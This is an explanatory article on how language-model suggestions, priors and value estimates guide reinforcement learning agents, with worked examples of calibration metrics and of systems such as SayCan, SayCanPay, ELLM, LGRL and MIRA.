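# Language-model plans and value estimates as guidance for reinforcement learning agents

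## How a reinforcement learning agent learns and what a language model can tell it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Such agents have learned to play board games and video games, manage energy systems and control robots. Their main drawback is that they may need many thousands of attempts before they do anything useful, and when rewards are rare they learn nothing from most of those attempts. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and that text contains a good deal about how people fetch, carry, cook and tidy. Researchers therefore use language models to shorten the agent's search for rewarding actions, by asking them for plans, rankings of actions, or estimates of how likely a step is to work. The answers can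 be overconfident, biased or wrong for the agent's environment.

### Fetching a cup

Suppose a robot has to bring a cup from a kitchen cupboard to the table. A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, whether the cupboard is open and what the gripper holds. An action is something the robot can do next, such as opening a door. After each action the environment returns a numerical reward, which here is 1 when the cup reaches the table and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The states, actions and rewards, together with a discount factor and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, form a Markov decision process. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this formal description,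 as does most of the field.

The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward worth less the later it comes. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same sum when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Fetching the cup takes five actions: walk to the cupboard, open it, grasp the cup, walk to the table, and put the cup down. The reward comes with the fifth action, so with γ = 0.9 and no mistakes, the starting state has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Walking to the cupboard also has a Q-value of 0.66. Walking to the window first adds one action, which lowers the Q-value to 0.59. An agent that knew these Q-values could act well without planning, by picking the action with the highest Q-value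 in each state.

The choice of γ affects how well Q-values can guide an agent. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates the optimal Q-values for a short corridor with a reward at one end. At γ = 0, only the last step into the goal has a Q-value above zero. At γ = 1, every action has the same Q-value because the agent can still reach the goal eventually, so the Q-values don't show which way to go. At γ = 0.9, the action on the shortest path has the highest Q-value at each position.

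The agent does not start with these numbers. It has to estimate them, and a common method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate a little after every action:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the robot has reached, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η is a step size. Suppose every estimate starts at zero. Until the first cup reaches the table, r and the maximum are both 0, so each correction is 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. With η = 0.5, the first success raises the Q-value of putting the cup down to 0.5 and leaves the other four steps at zero. The second success raises the Q-value of the step before it, walking to the table, to 0.225. In this simplest form of the method, the agent needs five successes before the first step, walking to the cupboard, has a value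 above zero.

Successes are also rare. Suppose the robot can choose among ten actions at every step, exactly one of them is right, and an experimenter resets the kitchen after five actions. If the robot chooses at random, it succeeds on average once in 10⁵ attempts. At a minute per attempt, it will work for about 69 days, on average, before it receives its first reward. Researchers call this the problem of sparse reward, and they call an agent sample-efficient if it reaches a given performance with little experience.

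If the robot instead chooses from a shortlist of two actions at each step, one of them right, blind choice succeeds about once in 32 attempts, or once every half hour. Outside advice is attractive because it can reduce the number of attempts in this way. A prior is a belief about good actions that the agent holds before it has experience of its own, and the shortlist is a crude one. But if the cup is in the dishwasher and the list contains only cupboards and drawers, the robot will never succeed while it keeps to the list. A prior that puts little or no probability on what is true of the environment is misspecified, and a badly misspecified prior can leave an agent worse off than having no prior.

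### Four forms of estimate

A language model can supply such a prior in several forms. The most direct is the probability it assigns to the text of an action. The model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it, and the probability of a phrase is the product of these. Longer phrases therefore tend to score lower, even when the actions they describe are just as good. If every token has probability 0.5, a three-token action scores 0.125 and a six-token action 0.016. Users often correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 0.5 for both. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) turns such scores into a prior over actions by scoring each action the environment permits and rescaling the scores so that they add up to one.

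A second form is the sampled proposal, in which the user prompts the model for the next action or a whole plan and uses the output. A single sample comes with no measure of confidence, but if the user draws twenty, the share that agree is a rough one. The user can also ask the model for a number ("how likely is it that the gripper can lift this cup?"). Asking works with any model that accepts a prompt, including commercial ones that don't provide token probabilities, but the stated numbers tend to cluster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the answers, wrong ones included, had a stated confidence below 0.5.

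In the last form, the model writes a program that computes the score. For the cup, the program might return 0.2 when the cupboard is open and 0.5 when the gripper holds the cup. The model runs only once, and running the program at every step takes much less computation than running the model each time. A person can also read the code before the robot learns from it.

These forms need not agree. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated numbers, or the reverse. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) therefore call for every evaluation to specify which signal it tests.

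### Why likely text is not a likely success

The likelihood a language model assigns to a phrase measures how well the phrase fits as text. The probability of success measures how likely a robot is to complete the action in a particular kitchen, and the expected reward also depends on whether the action helps with the task. A robot fetching a cup may succeed at "open the window" 99 times in 100 without getting any closer to the cup. Xiong and colleagues attribute the short-sighted choices of language models that act as policies to the gap between the likelihood of language and the return from the environment.

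Some of the gap comes from the wording. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that different words for the same thing divide the probability between them. Suppose a model gives "mug" 0.35, "cup" 0.25 and "plate" 0.40. "Plate" ranks first, although the model has put 0.60 on a thing to drink from. Another part of the gap arises because people leave out routine events when they write. Stories rarely mention that somebody opened the cupboard before taking out a cup, and Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) note in *Event knowledge in large language models* that how often an event appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens in the world.

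Evidence is mixed on whether likelihood at least separates possible events from impossible ones. Kauf and colleagues compared pairs of sentences and found that language models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher likelihood than "The laptop bought the teacher". The models were less consistent in favoring likely events over unlikely ones, such as a nanny tutoring a boy over a boy tutoring a nanny. In the first kind of pair, however, the possible event is also the typical one. To separate possibility from typicality, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared possible but odd sentences ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer") with impossible ones whose last word suits the topic ("…by the brake"). Every model they tested scored at or below chance on these pairs. In one family ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters,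 no model rose above chance on the English pairs at any point in training.

These were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and the test used their likelihoods without asking them a question. A current model asked in plain words may well answer correctly. The result still counts against any method that treats raw likelihood as a sign of feasibility, because advice is most useful to a robot in unusual situations. In some kitchens, for example, the only action that works is the less typical one of taking a cup out of the dishwasher.

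### Where the estimate enters

The output of a language model can enter the agent's work at five points.

- At run time it can help to choose the next action, as in SayCan, a robot system that multiplies the language model's score for each skill by a learned estimate of whether the skill will work from the current state.
- During exploration it can supply the goals that the agent tries to reach.
- As an action prior it can tilt the agent's policy, or its search through possible futures, towards some actions.
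- It can provide estimates for the value function, so that the agent does not start from zeros.
- It can serve as the reward, or as an addition to it.

How an agent uses a language model's output affects how much harm a mistake does. Bad advice at run time spoils an attempt, while a bad reward changes what the agent is learning to do.

Designers who use an action prior often want the agent to stay near it and yet be free to leave it when experience points elsewhere. For this they need a measure of distance between two probability distributions, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a prior p it is

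D(π‖p) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over the actions. Suppose the prior gives 0.8 to looking in the cupboard, 0.1 to the dishwasher and 0.1 to the drawer. The agent has learned that the cup is mostly in the dishwasher, and its policy is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The divergence is 1.46. Had the prior given the dishwasher only 0.001 and the cupboard 0.899, it would be 5.13, and with a prior of exactly zero it would be infinite. (The order matters: with policy and prior swapped, 5.13 becomes 1.97.)

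The agent then maximises its reward minus β times the divergence. At β = 0.01, the penalty for going to the dishwasher is 0.05, which hardly matters. At β = 0.5, the penalty is 2.6, which is more than the reward for the cup, so the agent does better by continuing to look in the wrong place. Xiong and colleagues use a weight of 0.01 for a related purpose, to keep a language model close to its original version while they fine-tune it.

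### Scoring the estimates

Suppose a language model estimates how likely a robot is to succeed at each of ten kitchen steps, and the robot then tries all ten. The model gives five steps a probability of 0.9, and four of these succeed. It gives the other five a probability of 0.7, and none succeeds.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about nine in ten steps with a forecast of 0.9 will work. Here the first group comes close, at 80%, and the second is far off. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. That gives ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.40, which is poor. The forecasts are too high in both groups, so the overconfidence, which is the average forecast minus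 the overall success rate, is also 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures, whatever the average probability. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 20 of them and ties in the other four, so AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92. These forecasts discriminate well even though they are badly calibrated.

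The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lower score is better, and here the score is 0.33. The table compares the model's forecasts with two alternatives.

| Forecasts for the ten steps | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model gave them: 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| The same 0.4 for every step | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
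| Corrected: 0.8 for the first group, 0 for the second | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The constant forecast has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the model, but it cannot help choose between steps. The third row shows that good discrimination is useful even when calibration is bad, because anyone with a record of outcomes can recalibrate the estimates without changing their order. In practice, that record has to come from far more than ten attempts, and not from the ones under test. Recalibration cannot make the constant forecast distinguish between steps, because it gives every step the same probability.

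The Brier score reflects both faults. Here it splits exactly into three terms: 0.25 for miscalibration, minus 0.16 for resolution (how far the two groups' success rates lie from the overall rate), plus 0.24 for the variability of the outcomes. ECE can miss large differences in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the same ECE for stated confidence and for agreement between repeated samples (0.036 and 0.043, though on different sets of questions), but agreement had more than twice the resolution. Training can also improve calibration without making confidence better at separating successes from failures. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for calibrated confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise.

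Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for systems in deployment. For an agent, which measure is more useful depends on how it uses the estimates. If the robot only has to pick the best of several actions, the order of the estimates is enough, and AUROC measures how well they are ordered. If it multiplies estimates along a plan, their values must also be accurate. Five steps estimated at 0.9 each give a 59% chance of success, but if the true rate is 0.8, the chance is 33%. A fixed threshold also requires accurate values. A rule that lets the robot go ahead whenever the forecast exceeds 0.6 would have it attempt all ten kitchen steps, including the six that fail.

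## SayCan: combining a language model's suggestions with learned feasibility estimates

SayCan chooses each of a robot's steps by multiplying a language model's score for how well the step suits the user's instruction by an estimate of whether the robot can do it. For some skills, that estimate comes from reinforcement learning. Researchers at Google and the robot developer Everyday Robots released the system in April 2022 and updated it that August. The system, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), was designed for requests such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) reports that the language model GPT-3 responded to that request by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, which is reasonable as text but doesn't help a robot that can't use one.

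### From an instruction to an action

The robot has a fixed list of skills. Each skill has a short description, a policy that moves the robot, and a feasibility estimate. In the main tests the robot could go to a place or an object, pick an object up and put it down, with 15 objects and five locations in an office kitchen. The researchers gave it the locations of the objects in advance, so "find a sponge" meant driving to a known spot. A decision takes five steps:

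1. The prompt shows the language model 17 sample requests, each with a numbered list of steps, and then the user's instruction.
2. The model gives every skill description a likelihood as the next step. It only scores descriptions, so it cannot introduce a step that is not on the list.
3. Each skill receives a feasibility estimate for the current state.
4. The system multiplies the two numbers and selects the skill with the highest product.
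5. The robot executes the skill, the system adds the description to the prompt, and the cycle starts again. It ends when "done" has the highest product.

SayCan justifies the multiplication by assuming that a skill that succeeds advances the instruction with a probability equal to the language model's likelihood, and that a skill that fails does not advance it. The product is then proportional to the probability that the skill makes progress.

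Suppose a user says "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up?" and the robot's camera shows no sponge. The numbers below are illustrative, but the outcome matches an example on the project's website.

| Skill | Language model | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Find a coke can | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
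| Put down the sponge | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

If the robot followed the language model's scores alone, it would try to pick up a sponge that is out of reach. When those scores are multiplied by the feasibility estimates, "find a sponge" scores highest instead. Once the robot has driven to the sponge, the feasibility estimate for picking it up rises, and that skill scores highest in the next round.

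### Reading a value as a probability of success

During training, the robot received a reward of 1 at the end of an attempt if it had carried out the skill, and 0 otherwise. If a skill succeeds with probability p from some state, and there is no discounting, the value of that state is

V = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The value function that reinforcement learning already produces therefore also serves as an estimate of feasibility. This only works without discounting, because discounting would give a slow skill a lower value even if it never failed.

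In the working system the match was looser. Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions in a simulator, together with a policy learned by reinforcement. On the real robot they used a different policy, which had learned by imitating human demonstrations and succeeded more often. The value thus described a policy that the robot was not following. The raw values also needed rescaling. For picking up objects they ran from about 0.2 when the skill was impossible to about 0.5 when it succeeded, so the researchers stretched that range to run from 0 to 1:

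feasibility = (V − 0.2) / 0.3, cut off at 0 and 1.

The other skills had no learned estimate in these tests. For going somewhere, the researchers based feasibility on distance, on a scale of 100 meters, so two places in the same kitchen get similar values. They set putting down to 1.0 in every state because the language model usually suggested it only after a pick-up. They set "done" to 0.1 so that the robot would stop when nothing else was feasible. The fixed value of 1.0 is why, in the table above, putting down a sponge that the robot does not hold scores higher than picking it up.

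### The test on 101 instructions

The August 2022 version used PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. The researchers gave it 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills. Three people judged each plan and each execution, and at least two had to consider it correct. The plan was correct for 84% of the instructions, and the robot carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%.

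The researchers also tested the robot without the feasibility estimates, using only the language model's scores to choose its plans. The share of correct plans fell to 67%.

| Type of instruction (number) | Correct plan, SayCan | Carried out, SayCan | Correct plan, language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill (15) | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Abstract nouns, "bring me a fruit" (15) | 67% | 47% | 53% |
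| Abstract verbs, "restock the chips" (15) | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out (15) | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| Different starting states (11) | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| Requests from the public (15) | 87% | 87% | 67% |
| Long tasks (15) | 73% | 47% | 67% |

The largest gain came on instructions that began from different states, for example with the can already in the robot's hand, where correct plans rose from two out of 11 to seven. Text alone gives the language model no information about what the gripper holds, so one would expect feasibility estimates to help most here. They made no difference when the user had already spelled out the steps.

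The gain also depended on the language model. Ichter and Hausman report that adding feasibility estimates raised the share of correct plans from 38% to 70% with FLAN, an older model. PaLM made fewer mistakes without them, and its gain was 17 points, compared with 32 for FLAN.

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35% to the feasibility estimates. When long tasks failed, it was usually because the language model stopped too early, for instance after bringing one object out of two. It also had trouble with negation ("a snack that isn't an apple"), although it handled some of these requests when prompted to write an explanation first. Wrong feasibility estimates caused most of the failures on instructions with different starting states.

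### SayCanPay and the needlessly long plan

A step can suit the instruction, be feasible, and still waste time. *SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) gives an example from BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms and doors. The agent has to pick up a purple box in the next room. The door is locked, a green ball blocks it, and the agent can carry only one object at a time. If the agent picks up the red key first, it has to drop the key to move the ball and then pick the key up again. That plan works but takes nine steps, counting the final "done", while a plan that moves the ball first takes seven.

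SayCan's two scores cannot distinguish between these opening actions. In the published example, the language model gives both picking up the key and picking up the ball a score of 0.99, and both have a feasibility of 0.96. SayCanPay multiplies these by a third score, the estimated payoff, which is 0.22 for the key and 0.25 for the ball. The products are 0.21 for the key and 0.24 for the ball, so the agent picks up the ball.

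The payoff model learns from an expert program's plans. The last action of each plan has a payoff of 1 and earlier actions have discounted payoffs, so an action that leads to the goal sooner scores higher. This discounting would distort a feasibility estimate, but here it adds information the feasibility estimate lacks, which is how soon an action leads to the goal. A separate small model estimates feasibility by learning to distinguish the expert's next action from actions that belong to other moments or other tasks. Some of those other actions would also have been feasible, so the model partly learns the expert's preferences.

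Hazra and colleagues tested four kinds of simulated task with two language models and two search methods, making 16 comparisons. Adding the payoff score to the other two scores increased the share of plans that reached the goal and were as short as the expert's by 0 to 14 percentage points. One search method kept three partial plans under consideration instead of committing to the best next action, and this often helped as much as the payoff score did.

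### Where the product goes wrong

The product is used only to rank skills, so an error that inflates every feasibility estimate by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. Errors that differ between skills can change it, and both the language model's likelihoods and the feasibility estimates are prone to them. The likelihoods depend on wording as well as usefulness. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelled skill name, or "a" in place of "an", could distort the scores, and that a prompt with too many examples about apples distorted the score for apples. The feasibility estimates are uneven because a learned value for one skill is compared with hand-set constants for others.

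An extreme language score or feasibility estimate can also decide the outcome on its own. Suppose a user has asked for a coke and an apple, and the robot has delivered the coke. The language model gives "done" 0.92 and "find an apple" 0.07. Even though "done" has a feasibility of only 0.1 and the apple skill has 0.95, the products are 0.092 and 0.067, so the robot stops without fetching the apple. A mistakenly low feasibility estimate can likewise override the language model. For picking up an object, a raw value below 0.2 becomes a feasibility of exactly zero, which makes the product zero however high the language score is.

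SayCanPay's tests on unfamiliar tasks show how much a poor feasibility estimate can hurt planning. In one test, the agent had to put blocks into bowls, with block colors and numbers that were absent from the training data for its feasibility and payoff models. When the language model Flan-T5 chose one action at a time using only its language score, 94 of 100 plans succeeded. Adding the feasibility estimate cut this to 26, and adding the payoff estimate cut it to 18, because the learned estimates overrode language-model choices that were mostly correct.

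Feasibility has less influence on the choice among skills that are all possible. Language scores can differ by a factor of 100, while a reliable skill and an unreliable one may have feasibilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so the estimate mainly rules out impossible steps. Ahn and colleagues' drawer test is an extreme case, because they counted every drawer skill as feasible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. All 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of them, mostly because it failed to open the drawer far enough or close it fully. The product of the two scores also doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, so a grasp that misses a cup and one that breaks it both count as no progress.

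The robot also cannot do anything that is missing from its list of skills, however good the estimates are. Ahn and colleagues call the range and quality of the skills the system's main bottleneck, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) still lists missing skills as a limit of this approach. In SayCanPay, the language model generates its own candidate actions, but the right one has to be among them. Hazra and colleagues tested a version with feasibility scores but no payoff scores on a variant of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When they replaced the language model with a program that always offered the correct action and two wrong ones, the share of plans that succeeded rose from 48% to 88%.

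After the robot attempts a skill, SayCan adds the skill's description to the prompt whether or not the attempt succeeded. If the gripper misses the sponge, the prompt still lists the sponge as picked up, and only the next feasibility estimates can reveal the problem. Unlike later systems such as KnowNo, SayCan also has no way to ask for help when it is unsure.

### What later robots kept

SayCan's success rates reflect the language models and robot skills of 2022. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single policy that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The distinction between a sensible step and a feasible one still applies. *TouchWorld* (2026), which describes a robot hand with a sense of touch, measures the two separately, because a planner can choose the wrong subtask for the scene or a correct one that the policy has not learned to do.

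Some systems still learn feasibility as a value. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner on failed attempts as well as successful ones. The probability the model assigns to a subgoal's text helps decide which plans the search explores, but the learned value alone determines the final choice. In simulation, scoring plans by the learned value instead of the model's own confidence raised the success rate from 50% to 61% for inserting plugs and from 66% to 75% for packing drawers, with larger gains on unfamiliar layouts. This is good evidence that a separate feasibility estimate is still useful with a newer model. However, the values are not calibrated probabilities. The training loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which by itself would turn a true success rate of 50% into a value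 of 0.7.

*Dream What I Can* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the split but drops the list of named skills. Its planner generates images of intermediate goals. The researchers train it on frames they select from robot videos, favoring frames that are easy to reach from one another and that end close to completing the task. The measure of reachability is discounted at 0.95 per step, so a goal the robot always reaches after 14 steps scores 0.49, about the same as one it reaches immediately half the time. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against reading the measure as a probability of success. With a small policy to carry out the plans, the system completed 91% of the tasks in LIBERO-Long, a simulated test of long manipulation tasks.

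Other designs do not use a value function. In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model plans, observes the outcome and adds a written account of each failure to the next prompt. Over five attempts, the robot steadily improved at stacking objects and emptying bowls, whereas a version without this feedback completed almost nothing. But the planner could rely too heavily on a single success and keep choosing a step that had since failed repeatedly. In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026), a conventional motion planner works out the movements for the model's subgoals, and the robot can gather more visual evidence or halt if the instruction seems impossible.

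*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the fixed list of skills. It describes a system that writes its own skills as programs and practices them before anyone gives it a task. The system judges feasibility by how often each skill has succeeded, preferring those with a good record and hiding those that keep failing. On LIBERO-PRO, another simulated test, it succeeded in 44% of trials, compared with 23% for an earlier program-writing agent. It can still build new skills only from the basic perception and movement functions its designers supplied.

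## Suggested goals and plans as a guide to exploration

SayCan uses a language model whenever the robot chooses a step. An agent can instead use a language model only during training, to guide what it tries, and learn from the environment's rewards which behaviors to keep. Intrinsic motivation, an older remedy for sparse rewards, gives the agent a bonus for something other than the task, usually novelty. But many new things are useless. An agent that seeks novelty may stay in front of a television showing static, because every frame is new.

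### ELLM: rewards for reaching suggested goals

ELLM (Exploring with LLMs) replaces the novelty bonus with a reward for doing something a language model has suggested. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) first tests it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. At each step, a program produces a text description of the agent's surroundings and possessions, such as "You see water, grass, cow, and diamond." The language model Codex then suggests goals such as "drink water" and "attack cow". After the agent acts, a second program describes what the agent did.

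To compare that description with the goals, a smaller language model, SentenceBERT, turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of a description c and a goal g is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(c, g) = E(c)·E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The agent's reward is the highest similarity between the description and any current goal if this exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. If the agent chops a tree and "chop tree" is a current goal, the texts are identical and the reward is 1. ELLM removes goals the agent has already reached in the same episode. Without this rule, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals.

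Crafter has 22 achievements, which *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a hierarchy up to eight levels deep, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. Du and colleagues made exploration harder by replacing the game's all-purpose "do" action with combinations of verbs and nouns. This raised the number of actions from 17 to 260, many of them senseless, such as "drink furnace". They also made enemies easier to defeat and reduced the materials needed to build tables. During pretraining, the first stage, ELLM received no reward from the game itself.

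| Agent | What earns a reward in pretraining | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Any sensible goal, from a hand-written list | About 9 |
| ELLM | Goals the language model suggests | About 6 |
| Novelty | Any verb–noun action in front of the right object, once per episode | Under 3 |
| RND | Situations that a prediction model finds unfamiliar | Under 3 |
| APT | States unlike others in the agent's memory | Under 3 |

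The comparison with the Novelty agent is the most informative, because that agent was also rewarded for goals expressed in words but had no language model to select them. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) supports the result with a different agent, which did significantly worse in Crafter when its goals were random. However, some of the knowledge in ELLM's suggestions came from the researchers, whose sample answers in the prompt contained six of the ten kinds of good action the agent was rewarded for. In a preliminary test with only two sample goals and longer instructions, the share of good suggestions fell from 65% to 34%, but the agent unlocked about as many achievements.

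The pretrained policy then helps a new agent learn a particular task. The new agent takes half of its exploratory actions from the pretrained policy instead of at random, so the language model affects which experiences it collects. The task's own reward still determines which actions it learns to prefer. ELLM was the only method that had some success on all seven of the Crafter tasks tested.

Du and colleagues also tested ELLM in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot puts away five misplaced objects in a room. Here the language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object belonged in a given place. In three of the four rooms, ELLM put more objects in the right place during pretraining than the other methods did.

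Asking a language model for suggestions at every step is slow and expensive. A query took 0.02 seconds, so queries would have taken about 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars over a run of five million steps. Du and colleagues avoided most of the queries by storing the answers and reusing them whenever the same description came up.

### LGRL: plans that the agent's critic can overrule

In Crafter, "chop tree" is a single action. Controlling a robot arm also requires choosing where to grip an object and how to turn it, and a choice that sounds sensible may be physically impossible. Ma's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Language-Guided Semantic Affordance Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, developed a system called LGRL for this problem. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Luijkx, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a revised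 version called LLM-TALE.

The main example is putting a box into a cupboard. Before the agent starts training, the language model GPT-4o responds to three kinds of prompt. It first divides the task into picking up the box and moving it to the cupboard. It then lists different ways to do each part. The robot can grip the box from the top or the side, and place it vertically or horizontally. Finally, it describes the position and orientation of the gripper for each option. The robot must not tilt the box, in case the contents spill, but the prompts leave this rule out, so the agent has to discover it from penalties during training.

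A simple controller moves the gripper in a straight line towards the suggested position, and the agent learns a correction to add to each movement:

action = controller's movement + learned correction

The agent receives a small reward for getting closer to the suggested position and a much larger one for completing the task. Its critic, the part that estimates values, also learns which of the language model's options are worth pursuing. The probability of choosing option i is proportional to

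exp(β V(s, gᵢ)) × cᵢ

where V(s, gᵢ) is the estimated value of pursuing that option from the current state and β sets how strongly values affect the choice. The factor cᵢ shrinks each time the agent chooses the option, down to a fixed minimum, so that neglected options get another chance. Suppose β is 5, the side grip has a value of 0.6 and the top grip 0.2. If both factors are 1, the agent chooses the side grip 88% of the time. Once its factor has fallen to 0.3, with the other still at 1, the share is 69%.

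Ma found that LGRL learned three simulated tasks about as efficiently as RLPD, a method that learns from demonstrations, when RLPD had 100 demonstrations. Luijkx and colleagues gave RLPD 25 demonstrations. Their system learned faster than RLPD in most comparisons, but did worse at inserting a peg when they trained it with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. These gains can't be attributed entirely to the language model, because RLPD had neither the straight-line controller nor the reward for approaching a suggested position.

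The researchers then moved the cupboard policy from simulation to a real robot without further training, and it succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. The controller alone, following the language model's plan without learned corrections, failed all 15 times because the robot hit the cupboard. The corrections were clearly necessary. However, the language model had proposed only where the gripper should go, and the straight path that led to the collisions came from the controller, so these failures do not measure the language model's judgement.

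LGRL still uses the language model's goals after training, because the finished policy adds its corrections to the controller's movements. The agent can choose among those goals and adjust how it reaches them, but it cannot add a grip that the language model left out. Both versions also require the objects' positions and work only with simple shapes such as boxes and drawer handles.

### MIRA: advice from memory that fades

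LGRL uses the language model only before training, so it cannot get new advice if the agent gets stuck. MIRA (Memory-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Agent) can, but it stores the advice it receives so that it rarely has to query the model again. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) tested MIRA mainly in gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms divided into squares. In one gridworld, DoorKey, the agent sees only part of the room and must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

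Before training, a language model supplies subgoals, such as "go to door", and short sequences of actions that should achieve them. MIRA stores each sequence with its subgoal, an estimate of the progress it makes and a measure of the language model's confidence. If the memory has not helped for several episodes in a row, MIRA queries the language model again, based on what the agent has recently seen. It accepts an answer only if the geometric mean of the token probabilities is at least 0.65 or, where those probabilities are unavailable, if at least two of three samples agree. When the agent finds a better sequence, MIRA replaces the stored one, and it deletes most entries that go unused for 100 episodes.

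When the agent takes an action, MIRA calculates how well it matches the memory:

U = confidence × estimated progress × subgoal match × action match

The action match is 1 if the position, direction and action all agree, 0.7 if only the direction differs, and lower or zero for weaker matches. If the confidence is 0.8, the estimated progress is 0.9 and the subgoal is the same, an action that differs only in direction gets a U of about 0.5.

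MIRA uses this number to adjust the advantage, A = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Before the agent has found any rewards, its estimates of A are close to zero or mostly noise, so MIRA replaces them with

adjusted advantage = ηA + ξU

Suppose A is 0.01, U is 0.5, η is 1 and ξ is 0.25. The memory then contributes 0.125, far more than the agent's own estimate. During training, ξ falls towards zero and η rises towards one. By the time A is 0.3 and ξ is 0.01, the memory contributes only 0.005. Unlike reward shaping, this method leaves the reward unchanged.

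*When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to fade out guidance, in the related setting of training language models to solve reasoning problems. Guidance makes the early updates less noisy but also biases them. As training goes on, there is less noise left to remove while the bias accumulates, so the best weight for guidance falls. Nourzad and Joe-Wong prove that MIRA's updates approach those of ordinary PPO as ξ goes to zero. This removes the advice from later updates, but the agent may still keep some of what it learned from earlier ones.

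On DoorKey, the advice gathered before training helped modestly on its own, and a few queries during training helped much more. The final return in the table is the average total reward per episode at the end of training.

| Agent | Queries allowed during training | Final return on DoorKey |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without advice | 0 | 0.01 |
| MIRA | 0 | 0.30 |
| MIRA | 10 | 0.90 |
| MIRA | 20 | 0.91 |

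In a version of DoorKey with distracting objects, MIRA used about 30 queries per run, while LLM4Teach, in which the agent learns to imitate a language model, used more than 500. LLM4Teach learned faster at first, but the two reached similar final returns. On unfamiliar DoorKey layouts, MIRA succeeded 95% of the time and LLM4Teach 97%. Nourzad and Joe-Wong found no statistically significant difference between them on any task, but with so few training runs they could easily have missed one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in DoorKey return runs from 0.18 in MIRA's favor to 0.21 in LLM4Teach's favor.

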